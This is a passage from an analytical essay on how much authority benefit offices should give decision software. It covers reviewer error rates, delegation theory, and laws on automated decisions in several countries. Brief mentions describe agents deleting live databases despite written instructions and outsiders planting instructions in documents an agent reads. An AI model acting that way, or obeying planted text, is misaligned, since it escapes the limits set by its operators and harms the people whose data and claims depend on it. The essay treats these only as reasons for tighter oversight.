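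Reviewers also need information that the software lacks. The judges who did better than the algorithm seem to have had such information and known how to use it. Michigan's fraud investigators worked from the same averaged wages as the computer and repeated its mistakes. An explanation from the software is a poor substitute, because Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. This problem is probably worse now that language models can write fluent reasons for almost anything.

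The software may also determine what the reviewer considers. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the right to sign. Asking the system to think again may not help much. Park compared versions of the same model before and after the training that gives it the developer's values, and the later version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it good reason to. A manager who only chooses among the model's suggestions may never see an option that the training ruled out.

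Officials also need the right to reject the software's advice, but a formal right isn't enough. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks. If someone released on bail commits a murder, the judge can point to the software's advice only if it recommended release. Here the effect was more lenient bail, but in a benefit office that rewards savings, the same pressure could make staff afraid to overturn a refusal.

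If an office reviews only the cases in which staff disagreed with the software, agreeing is the safer choice for them. The office could reduce this pressure by also auditing a sample of the cases in which they agreed.

### Rare errors and careless corrections

Reviewers also need to meet errors often enough to keep looking for them. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment based on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Finding an error in a benefit file is a different task, but attention would probably not last any better there. Airports respond by mixing fake images of weapons in with the real baggage scans, and an office could do the same with test files that contain known errors. The office could then also measure what share of errors its reviewers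 catch, which few institutions seem to know.

Making the software more accurate creates a second difficulty. Reviewers can add errors as well as remove them. If the software's error rate is e, the reviewer corrects a share d of its errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct decisions, then

error rate after review = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

Review reduces errors only if f is less than e × d / (1 − e). Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the software's errors and reads eighty files a day:

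| Software's error rate | Errors in a day's files | Correct decisions the reviewer can overturn before doing net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 12.5% |
| 3% | 2.4 | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.25% |

When the machine gets 20% of decisions wrong, even a fairly careless reviewer reduces the number of errors. When it gets only 0.5% wrong, the reviewer goes days without seeing an error. A reviewer who catches half of those errors still makes the results worse overall if they wrongly overturn more than about one in 400 correct decisions. Even catching half is a generous assumption, because people pay less attention when errors are rare.

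At the benefit office, a reviewer who corrects half of the software's 3,000 errors but wrongly overturns 2% of its 97,000 correct decisions leaves 1,500 errors in place and adds 1,940 new ones. The total of 3,440 is more than the software made alone. Review that changes many decisions may well make them worse overall, though review also tends to deteriorate over time when it rarely changes anything.

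This dilemma is worse for some kinds of review than others. The table counts every error equally. If a claimant can lose their home over a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful approval costs the government a few hundred dollars, the office can let reviewers overturn refusals but not approvals. A careless reviewer will then waste some money but can't refuse anybody who qualifies. Reviewers can also concentrate on cases where they are likely to have extra information. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* suggests allowing overrides only in cases with data errors or unusual facts. That isn't easy to arrange, since people tend to think many of their cases are unusual.

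Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that in Dane County it would be best to show the judge the score only for defendants with several high risk scores. Even this policy would have reduced the judge's error rate by just one percentage point, so at least in that court, there wasn't much to gain from combining the judge's decisions and the score more cleverly.

Green would require an agency to publish evidence, before adopting an algorithm, that it improves decisions and that the planned form of human review works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve. The burden of proof belongs with the agency, because it controls the data and can run the trial. These requirements would also delay good systems, which would do harm if the officials they would replace are as poor as the bail judges.

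### Comparing whole arrangements

Where officials' performance has been measured, it has often been bad. The objection that officials are fallible therefore defeats one common argument for limiting AI, which compares a flawed machine with an imaginary good official. But officials rarely work unchecked. A claimant can ask for another caseworker or appeal to a tribunal, and a manager may notice if one employee refuses twice as many people as the others. A fair comparison would include the checks on both the machine and the official, and cover all the decisions each would make.

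Suppose the benefit office's human staff wrongly refuse 6% of claims, twice the software's rate, and appeals correct 40% of those errors.

| Arrangement | Decisions | Error rate | Share corrected | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials with a working appeal | 100,000 | 6% | 40% | 3,600 |
| Software with the same appeal | 100,000 | 3% | 40% | 1,800 |
| Software with an appeal that hardly ever succeeds | 100,000 | 3% | 3% | 2,910 |
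| Software with a working appeal and three times the cases | 300,000 | 3% | 40% | 5,400 |

If nothing else changes, the software is clearly better, because refusing to use it would leave another 1,800 people wrongly without benefits. Making appeals nearly useless removes most of that advantage. The last arrangement leaves the most errors, even though the software is still twice as accurate as an official.

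In practice the number of decisions does rise, as it did with Robodebt, because software makes each one cheap, but more decisions aren't always worse. If the extra 200,000 cases are people who would otherwise wait a year for a first payment, most of them gain from a quick answer. But every error is a new harm if the government would otherwise have left those people alone.

The share of errors that get corrected may also differ between officials and software. If an office uses the same model to decide claims and to review them, the review will tend to miss the errors the model made in deciding, so the 40% in the table will be too high for the software, perhaps by a lot.

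An office can measure most of this before committing to the software. It could randomly assign claims to staff or the software, keep the same route of appeal for both, and have independent experts recheck a sample from each, including cases where nobody complained. Rechecking is the expensive part, and an office that has already decided to buy the software has little reason to pay for it.

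## How much authority should a fallible agent be given?

An office that has measured how often its software makes mistakes still has to decide what the software may do with its conclusions. Economists studied this problem long before current AI, mostly with managers and officials in mind, and much of their theory also applies to software.

### When an agent should be allowed to act

It seems that an extra option can't hurt, because an agent can always leave it unused. In 1983 the economist Ronald Heiner argued that this is wrong for agents who make mistakes. An agent who can't tell when an option is appropriate will sometimes use it at the wrong time, and may do better without it. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, explains Heiner's test, which allows an action only if

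r / w > ((1 − p) / p) × (l / g)

Here p is the share of cases in which acting is right, r is the chance that the agent acts when it should, and w is the chance that it acts when it shouldn't. g is the gain from acting rightly, and l is the loss from acting wrongly. Heiner called the left side the reliability ratio and the right side the tolerance limit. The test compares the expected gain, p × r × g, with the expected loss, (1 − p) × w × l.

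Suppose 5% of benefit claims are fraudulent. Penalising a fraudulent claim recovers $1,000, while a false penalty costs $5,000, including what the claimant loses. The software penalises 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, so its reliability ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. This is below the tolerance limit of (0.95 / 0.05) × (5,000 / 1,000) = 95, so the software should not penalise anyone by itself. Over 10,000 claims, it would catch 450 frauds and recover $450,000, but it would also penalise 475 honest people at a cost of $2.375 million, for a net loss of $1.925 million.

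With a false-alarm rate of 5%, more than half of the people penalised are honest, because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 19 to 1. At these stakes, penalties do more good than harm only if at least five in six are deserved. Even if the software caught every fraudster, only about half would be. To reach five in six, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.95%.

If the same software only flags claims for a reliable reviewer, a false flag costs $50 in staff time and delay. The tolerance limit drops to 0.95, far below 18. Using the software gains about $426,000 over 10,000 claims, before the cost of reviewing the true flags.

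This result depends heavily on how many false flags the reviewer rejects, because each one the reviewer approves becomes a $5,000 mistake. Flagging pays only if the reviewer rejects at least 82% of them. If the reviewer rejects only half, the gain becomes a loss of about $760,000. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists resisted fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

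The choice of cases matters as much as the software's accuracy. Before Robodebt, Australian officers looked only at the most suspicious files. If 25% of preselected claims were fraudulent, the tolerance limit for penalties would be 15, and software with a ratio of 18 would pass. Its ratio would probably be lower on such files, though, because honest claims that look suspicious are hard to tell from fraud. A government that extends the same software to weaker cases raises the limit the software has to meet.

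Passing the test is a minimum requirement. At the break-even point, the software would penalise about 90 honest people, at a cost of $5,000 each, so that the government could recover $450,000 from others. Many people would find this trade unacceptable even though it satisfies the formula.

In later work with Thomas Miceli, Langlois considered an agent who can pay to learn the facts before acting. If a correct decision is worth $1,000, a wrong one is worth nothing and the agent's guess is right 90% of the time, checking first is worthwhile whenever it costs less than $100. In their model, it is better to ignore the agent altogether if always giving the same answer would produce fewer mistakes. The fraud software classifies 94.75% of claims correctly, but an office that assumed every claimant was honest would be right 95% of the time.

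### Capping the agent's choices

Heiner's test suits yes-or-no powers, but many decisions are about amounts. In the 1970s the economist Bengt Holmström set out what is now the standard problem, in which a principal delegates to an agent who knows more about each case but wants something different. The principal can't see what the agent sees and can't pay the agent to behave, but can choose the set of decisions the agent may pick from.

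Suppose an office makes emergency grants, and the right amount for an applicant is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The agent knows the right amount but always wants to pay $400 more. The usual measure of loss is the squared error, so a $400 error counts four times as much as a $200 error. With amounts in thousands of dollars, letting the agent choose freely gives an average loss of 0.4² = 0.16. Paying everybody $500 gives an average loss of only 0.083, so the office does better by ignoring the agent's knowledge than by giving it full authority. Letting the agent choose any amount up to $600 is better than either, with an average loss of 0.075.

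Under this cap, someone who needs $100 gets $500, and someone who needs $900 gets $600. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) states that the best cap is the single amount the principal would choose for all the cases the cap affects. A $600 cap affects everyone who needs more than $200, and their needs average $600, halfway between $200 and $1,000.

In this example, for a bias b of up to half the range, the best cap is 1 − b and the loss under it is b² − (4/3)b³:

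| Agent's bias | Loss with full delegation | Loss if everyone gets $500 | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.010 | 0.083 | $900 | 0.009 |
| $250 | 0.063 | 0.083 | $750 | 0.042 |
| $400 | 0.160 | 0.083 | $600 | 0.075 |
| $500 | 0.250 | 0.083 | $500 | 0.083 |

A more biased agent should have less discretion. Suppose the agent knows exactly what each applicant needs. With a bias of $400, using that knowledge reduces the loss by only a tenth compared with paying everyone the same. With a bias of $500, it does not reduce the loss at all.

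Holmström proved that a range of permitted choices is optimal in a setting like this one. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that the result holds more generally if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. With software, then, the office can set the range once and let the agent use what it knows within it, instead of approving every decision.

Letting the agent choose any amount within a range isn't always best. In an example adapted from Jia's *Random Cap* (2026), the right grant is always either $400 or $900, and the agent wants to pay $100 more than that. If the office allows only those two amounts, the agent picks the one closer to what it wants to pay, which is always the right one. No cap can achieve this, because a cap high enough to allow $900 also lets the agent pay $500 to people who should get $400.

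Jia also considers a principal who knows the average case but not how cases vary around it. Drawing the cap at random then gives a better worst-case guarantee than any fixed cap. A random cap would be hard to defend in a benefit office, though, because two people with identical needs could receive different grants by chance.

With a new AI system, the office often doesn't know the bias either. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that a principal who knows only the largest possible bias, and wants the best guarantee, should set the rule as if the agent had that bias. In the grants example, the loss from this caution is fairly small. A $600 cap loses 0.021 if the agent turns out to be unbiased, while a $900 cap loses 0.102 if the bias turns out to be $400, which is worse than paying everyone $500. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that one cap for all agents, rather than different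 terms for different vendors, is best if large errors are sufficiently worse than small ones.

All of this assumes that the agent already knows the facts. When an agent has to work to learn them, Ball and Gao find that the principal should sometimes forbid the choice the agent would make if it learned nothing. For example, a caseworker who can't fall back on a standard payment has to read the file. Software can raise a similar problem, because a vendor that pays for every page its model reads has a reason to cut the reading short.

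### Bias and random error need different remedies

A biased agent that always pays $400 too much has the same squared loss, 0.16, as one that makes random errors, paying $400 too much half the time and $400 too little the other half.

Averaging helps only with random errors. If the office averages the amounts suggested by four erratic agents whose errors are unrelated, the loss falls to 0.04, but it stays at 0.16 if the four agents share the same bias. By contrast, a $600 cap cuts the biased agent's loss to 0.075 but the erratic agent's only to 0.117, because it doesn't limit underpayments. The office would need to add a $400 floor to cut the erratic agent's loss to 0.075 too.

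Software also allows a remedy that Holmström's problem rules out. If an office discovers that a program always adds $400, it can subtract $400 from every answer. A person whose manager did this might start adding $800, but a fixed program won't adjust, so correcting a known and constant bias works better than capping the program's answers. The correction could stop working if the developer keeps training the program on the grants that get paid, since the program may then learn to add more.

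Many of the failures in automated government were closer to bias than to random error. Repeating Robodebt's income averaging, or running it on more computers, would have produced the same false debts.

### How a manager loses control without giving it up

Anyone who keeps the right to overrule an agent may still end up approving nearly everything. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how this can happen even when nobody is lazy or deceived. The principal in their model learns enough to make a good choice with probability E, and the agent learns enough with probability e. A principal who hasn't learned enough accepts the agent's recommendation, because choosing blindly would be worse. The agent therefore has real authority in

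(1 − E) × e

of cases. If a manager properly examines one case in five and the software has a recommendation in 90% of cases, the software in effect decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of them.

The manager's payoff from each decision, before the cost of examining cases, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is the value of the best choice and α is the share of that value the manager gets, on average, when the agent chooses. With B at $1,000 and α at 0.8, the payoff is $200 + $576 = $776. Now suppose the workload doubles, so that the manager can examine only one case in ten. The software's share rises to 81%, but the manager's payoff falls only to $748, a loss of less than 4%. A manager in this position has little reason to ask for more staff. What claimants lose from worse decisions doesn't enter the calculation unless someone makes the manager pay for it.

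Aghion and Tirole find that real authority also shifts downwards when decisions are urgent, when managers have too many subordinates, or when several superiors must all agree before anyone can intervene. They see a benefit too, since subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when their manager is less likely to overrule them. That is a serious reason to give people discretion, but a much weaker reason to give it to software, which keeps searching without an incentive.

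They also note that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it for lack of time. A caseworker who opens the file only after seeing the software's recommendation is in a similar position. An office could have caseworkers decide a random sample of claims before the software's recommendation is shown, which would also reveal how often they reach a different answer without seeing the recommendation.

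### Two reviewers in series or in parallel

A pair of equally skilled reviewers can make very different mistakes depending on how an office combines their decisions. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares a series arrangement, where a project goes ahead only if both reviewers accept it, with a parallel one, where either reviewer's acceptance is enough. If each reviewer independently accepts a project with probability q, it goes ahead with probability q² in series and q × (2 − q) in parallel. The series arrangement therefore rejects more good projects but accepts fewer bad ones.

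Neither arrangement is better in general. If good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, the parallel one does better when the chance of accepting a good project and the chance of accepting a bad one add up to less than 1. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring parallel decisions were more plausible for an economy, where an inventor turned away by one firm can try another.

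Penalties are a different matter, since a false one costs five times as much as a justified one recovers. The table returns to the fraud example and gives every reviewer the software's original error rates:

| Who must agree before the office penalises a claimant | Frauds caught | Honest people penalised | Net result over 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 450 | 475 | −$1,925,000 |
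| Either of two | 495 | 926 | −$4,136,000 |
| Both of two | 405 | 24 | +$286,000 |
| All of three | 365 | 1 | +$359,000 |
| All of four | 328 | Almost none | +$328,000 |

*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses the best number of reviewers given the cost of each evaluation. In this example the best number is three even if reviews are free, because a fourth reviewer would let more fraud through but protect few additional honest people.

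The good results in the table require the two reviewers' errors to be unrelated. Once the correlation exceeds about 0.13, penalties that need both reviewers to agree lose money again, and the language models in Kohli's study had an average correlation of 0.39. Adding a second model would therefore not justify letting the software penalise people. The second reviewer needs different evidence, such as pay records from the employer.

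An appeal puts two decision-makers in series, because an appealed refusal stands only if the second agrees with it. Appeals are weaker than automatic review because they cover only the people who manage to appeal.

### Rules for delegating to software

Heiner's test applies to one action at a time, so an office should also grant powers one at a time. The fraud software may flag claims but may not penalise claimants, and a general instruction to "handle fraud" would leave that distinction unclear. Any action the office hasn't explicitly authorised should go to a person. The computer system's permissions should also enforce these limits, since the agents that deleted live databases show that written instructions don't guarantee compliance.

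Besides capping the size of decisions, which limits the damage from any one of them, an operator can cap their rate to limit how many go wrong before anybody notices. Suppose a benefit office needs eight weeks to notice a fault and is willing to risk 40 wrongful refusals in that time. If the software wrongly refuses 3% of claims, it can decide about 1,330 claims in eight weeks. But a bad update might raise the rate to 20%, and the software would then reach 40 wrongful refusals after only 200 claims. The office should base its cap on the higher rate, because the cap is meant to limit harm while a fault goes unnoticed. If the office could notice faults within one week, it could let the software decide 200 claims a week instead of 25, at the same risk.

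Making decisions easier to undo can achieve as much as a large improvement in accuracy. If the office waits 30 days before collecting a penalty and gives the claimant a chance to reply, a false penalty might cost $800 instead of $5,000. The tolerance limit then falls from 95 to 15.2, so the software, with its ratio of 18, passes. Without the delay, developers would have to eliminate about four fifths of its false penalties for it to pass. Some fraudsters will spend the money during the wait, but the software still passes as long as the average recovery stays above about $845.

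An appeal should go to someone who can collect new evidence, and its outcome should affect the rule as well as the individual case. When Robodebt lost at a tribunal, only the individual case changed. An office could commit in advance to suspending the software's authority after a set number of successful appeals on the same ground.

Authority should also expire. If fraud falls from 5% of claims to 4%, the limit for the delayed penalty rises from 15.2 to 19.2, and software that used to pass now fails. The software itself hasn't changed, so monitoring its behaviour wouldn't reveal the problem. An expiry date forces somebody to redo the calculation and requires whoever wants to continue to justify it.

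The software may also change without the office's consent. Park calls the usual arrangement "stacked delegation", because the office delegates to a model whose limits the vendor has already set through training. The office can change its prompts and procedures but not those limits. The office should therefore approve only a particular version of the model, and that approval should lapse when the vendor replaces it.

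Finally, software should be given more authority only when it has a measured record at the job. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of false penalties is below 0.95%, an auditor would need about 315 honest claims in a row with no false penalty. That test is too short to be fair, because software with a true rate of 0.5% would pass it only about one time in five. Checking a couple of thousand claims would be fairer, and a large benefit office could manage that.

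This approach does not work for rare disasters. Showing that an error happens less than once in 100,000 decisions takes about 300,000 correct decisions in a row. No nuclear warning system will handle that many real alarms, and simulated alarms may differ from real ones in important ways. A good record can justify more authority over small, frequent decisions, but it is very weak evidence of how the same system would handle a rare and grave one.

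### Proposals from 2026

Several researchers have recently tried to turn ideas like these into designs for AI agents. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes "delegation envelopes", sets of actions that an institution approves in advance. An action falls inside the envelope if it fits the task, relies on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted method and is within the agent's authority.

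The main example is an agent that rebooks business trips. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the new fare costs at most $200 more. It must use the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. The agent must ask about a fare increase close to the limit and get approval for international travel. If approval doesn't come, it releases any fare it has on hold.

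This is close to a cap in Holmström's sense, with added rules about evidence. Armesto and Kolb also note that steps allowed separately may be forbidden together. An employee may be allowed to draft payments and to approve payments, but not to approve a payment they drafted. Spending limits also need to cover combined spending, because an agent with a $200 limit per trip can spend an extra $10,000 by rebooking fifty trips.

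In a more flexible version, the more serious the action, the more confident the agent must be that all four conditions hold. An agent that is 95% sure of each condition is only about 81% sure of all four, if its doubts about them are independent. If a mistake would do five times as much harm as a correct action would do good, the agent must be more than 83% sure before acting, so 95% confidence in each condition is not enough.

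Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that people usually signal the limits of their knowledge, whereas current AI systems write with nearly the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds, and their stated confidence is only weakly related to their reliability. If this is right, limits on an agent's authority offer little protection when they rely on the agent's own confidence estimates. The institution needs to compare those estimates with actual outcomes before relying on them.

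Dykstra gives further reasons why methods for delegating to people don't transfer directly. Employees bear responsibility by default, and review procedures evolved to match the speed of human work. Outsiders can also steer a software agent by planting instructions in the documents it reads, which is usually easier than deceiving an employee. Dykstra's proposed remedies include evidence that is separate from the agent's own account, and a record of the assumptions behind each grant of authority, so that the authority can lapse when an assumption fails. Dykstra would test how long the authority takes to lapse after that failure. Robodebt did badly by a similar measure, since it ran for more than two years after the tribunal had begun rejecting its central assumption.

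*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, puts more weight on whether anyone can check the result. It would let a system delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the task is too subjective or costly to verify, the system should keep splitting it until each part can be checked with an available test. The paper also proposes tighter limits on actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a database, than on easily reversed ones, such as drafting an email.

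Splitting a task into parts works well for software, where each part can have its own tests, but it is less reassuring for a benefit decision. The arithmetic in every Robodebt calculation would have passed a test, and the mistake was visible only in the decision as a whole.

The proposals differ most on how quickly authority should change. Tomašev and colleagues imagine markets in which AI agents bid for tasks and each agent's autonomy changes continually as evidence about it arrives. Armesto and Kolb want boundaries that people can inspect and reuse. Constant adjustment seems reasonable for passing coding tasks between agents, but it would be a poor choice for decisions about people's rights, because a claimant challenging a refusal needs to know what the system was allowed to do on the day it decided.

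There is little evidence so far about how much harm any of these designs prevents. Armesto and Kolb describe theirs as a conceptual framework and research agenda, and they add that an action can be authorised under a bad policy. Robodebt, for example, might have fitted inside an envelope, since the government had approved both the data and the method.

### Quantities that are hard to measure

In the fraud example, p, r and w are given, but an office rarely knows them. It investigates the claims the software flags, so it learns how many flags were false but doesn't see the fraud the software missed. To estimate p and r, it has to investigate a random sample of all claims, including many that look ordinary.

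Heiner's test is better at ruling out bad arrangements than at settling close cases, because even a large sample may leave the true fraud rate uncertain. If an audit of 1,000 claims finds 50 frauds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.6% to 6.4%. The tolerance limit for immediate penalties would then be between 73 and 134, far above the software's ratio of 18, so the office can confidently refuse. For delayed penalties the limit would be between about 12 and 21, so the office can't tell from the audit whether the software passes.

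Delegating also changes the quantities themselves. Once fraudsters learn what the software looks for, r will fall. Honest people may stop claiming because they fear a false accusation, and an audit of claims won't show their loss. Bias is also hard to measure when experts disagree about the right decision, as they often do about how generous a grant should be.

The loss from a wrong decision, l, is probably the easiest quantity to misstate on purpose. A false penalty might cost the office only $300 in administration, while the claimant bears the other $4,700. If the office counts only its own costs, the tolerance limit falls from 95 to 5.7, and the software would be allowed to penalise people by itself. The office's incentive can be even worse, because a false debt that nobody challenges looks like revenue. Someone other than the agency that collects the money should therefore decide what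 a wrongful penalty costs.

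## What limits does the law place on handing decisions to machines?

An agency that gains from wrongful penalties has little reason to restrict its own software, so restrictions mostly have to come from legislatures and courts. Existing laws ban some fully automated decisions, reserve a few decisions for people, and require oversight, a way to appeal, and stronger safeguards when the stakes are higher. Nearly all of these laws depend on distinguishing decisions from advice, and an institution can often choose which of the two to call its software's output.

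### Bans on fully automated decisions

The best-known ban is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A government can therefore exempt itself by passing a law. Germany lets its agencies fully automate an administrative decision if a law authorises this and an official would have had no discretion.

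An office can get around legal limits on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click a button, but the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no effective protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, wouldn't officially have made a decision.

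The SCHUFA ruling depends on what actually determines a decision rather than on who signs it, so it would probably cover the benefit caseworker who approves eighty recommendations a day without checking them. But the court didn't define how "strongly" a decision must draw on a score for the ruling to apply. In that case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time, and nobody knows how the court would treat a lender that follows the score in 60% of cases. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive by itself.

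The rate of agreement is also a poor test, because a reviewer who never opens the file will agree with accurate software about as often as a careful one, which is nearly all the time. In July 2025 guidance, the Dutch data protection authority instead asked reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

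Article 22 has changed the outcome of some individual cases. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber had in effect dismissed drivers automatically, because staff played little more than a symbolic part. But the drivers had to sue to get that ruling, and there is no good measure of how many companies changed their practices without a lawsuit. The article would also have done little for the Dutch parents in the childcare benefits affair, because most of the harm came from decisions officials made themselves.

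In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise draft from February 2026 left the change out, which suggests that member states' governments agreed with the objection. Article 22 will keep its present structure unless the final text restores the change.

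Britain has gone further in the direction the Commission wanted. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the general restriction applies only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations may automate other significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and have a person intervene. A disability benefit office would still face the stricter rule because it relies on medical evidence, but an office that handles unemployment claims mostly wouldn't.

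The British Act counts a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that the phrase is hard to apply to credit scoring and content moderation, because they often rely on automated triage. If software clears 900 of 1,000 applications and sends the other 100 to staff, people are involved in the programme but not in most of its decisions.

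### Safeguards that grow with the stakes

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts the federal government's automated systems into four impact levels by how much harm they could do. The table shows the main differences between the levels in the 2023 version. The government has since amended the directive, but its May 2026 guidance still requires stronger review and more human involvement at higher levels.

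| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effects of a decision | Reversible and brief | Probably reversible and short-term | Hard to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
| Expert review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Who may make the final decision | Software | Software | A person | A person |
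| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Who must approve the system | No special approval | No special approval | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Reversibility thus helps determine how much authority the software may have, much as it does in Heiner's test. A department finds its level by filling in a questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk give a score of up to 169, and Level III begins at 51% of the maximum. Another 41 questions cover precautions such as consultation and data quality. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions can take 15% off its risk score.

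Suppose a system scores 95 for risk, or 56% of the maximum. That puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. The deduction for precautions lowers its score to about 81, or 48%, which puts it at Level II, where the software may decide alone. Credit for precautions can therefore remove the most important one, the human decision, though giving such credit is reasonable in principle. The guidance also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer to a question, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk makes a system look safer.

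The directive deals with automated advice better than most rules do. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that only give an officer a score, a recommendation or even a summary of the file, so a department can't avoid it just by having a person sign the decision. A department may be able to avoid the directive by describing a system's work as calculation, because automated calculations and clear-cut statutory rules are excluded. Officials could have described Robodebt's averaging that way, although the directive does cover matching data from several sources for an officer.

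Another gap is that the directive doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which also pays the country's child benefit. In the Dutch scandal, a tax agency was also in charge, so a Canadian version could fall outside the rules.

Little evidence exists on whether the directive has changed any decisions. A related measure is the public register of federal AI systems that Canada opened in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 of its entries, from 42 departments and agencies. Departments used 86% of the systems internally, and the entries mostly described the technology and left out the discretion and training of the people who work with it. The study covers what departments disclosed, so it can't establish whether they kept AI away from the public because of the directive or had never planned to use it there.

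The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document complaints and every case in which staff override the software, then use these records to correct problems. The records may eventually help auditors too, who could at least see which departments' staff never override the software.

Canada's questionnaire also asks departments why they want to automate at all. In the United States, too many state leaders skip that question and go straight to how to use AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026).

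### Duties to oversee and to hear appeals

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, although awareness alone is unlikely to prevent it. A related article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

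These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Decisions on public benefits are in the same category. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. So there can't yet be any evidence of whether Article 14 works in practice.

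The Act covers much AI that only advises, but it exempts systems that don't materially influence a decision, including those that do "preparatory" work. The developer is the first to judge whether a system qualifies. A vendor might describe a tool that sorts benefit files as preparatory, even if the files it puts last never get a proper reading. Systems that profile individuals don't qualify for the exemption, so the Act should still cover most tools of this kind.

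American federal agencies must follow a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It defines an AI system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system.

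A system still falls under this definition when a person signs the decision. But an agency can argue that the software was one consideration among several, as the Medicare agency might by pointing to the clinicians in its approval trial. Agencies' own chief AI officers can also grant waivers. The memorandum is an instruction within the executive branch, not a statute, so someone who loses a benefit normally can't sue under it.

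Australia still has no general law on automated decisions, although Robodebt gave it strong reason to pass one. After the Royal Commission reported on Robodebt in 2023, the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, and promised to consider a legal framework and a body to audit automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It also introduced a bill that would oblige public servants to assist the Ombudsman's investigations (iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*). The bill addresses one specific failure, which was that officials had misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt.

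The framework has developed slowly. A public consultation ended in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require risk assessments and explanations and would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government was unlikely to support it and was still consulting on its own version, according to an article on Chaney's website (Kate Chaney MP, 2026).

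Meanwhile, Australia's parliament was considering a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher warned that the bill would allow automated decisions with very few safeguards. They wanted it to specify which decisions are safe to automate and to add effective review (Santow and Sacher, 2026). The bill passed in August (Weisenberger, 2026, *Robodebt encore?*). Australia's experience suggests that even a scandal that costs billions doesn't guarantee general limits on automation.

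A right of appeal can also achieve very little. In South Africa, it took a court ruling to strike down the rules behind the automated relief-grant checks, and the government is contesting that ruling.

### Decisions that only a person may make

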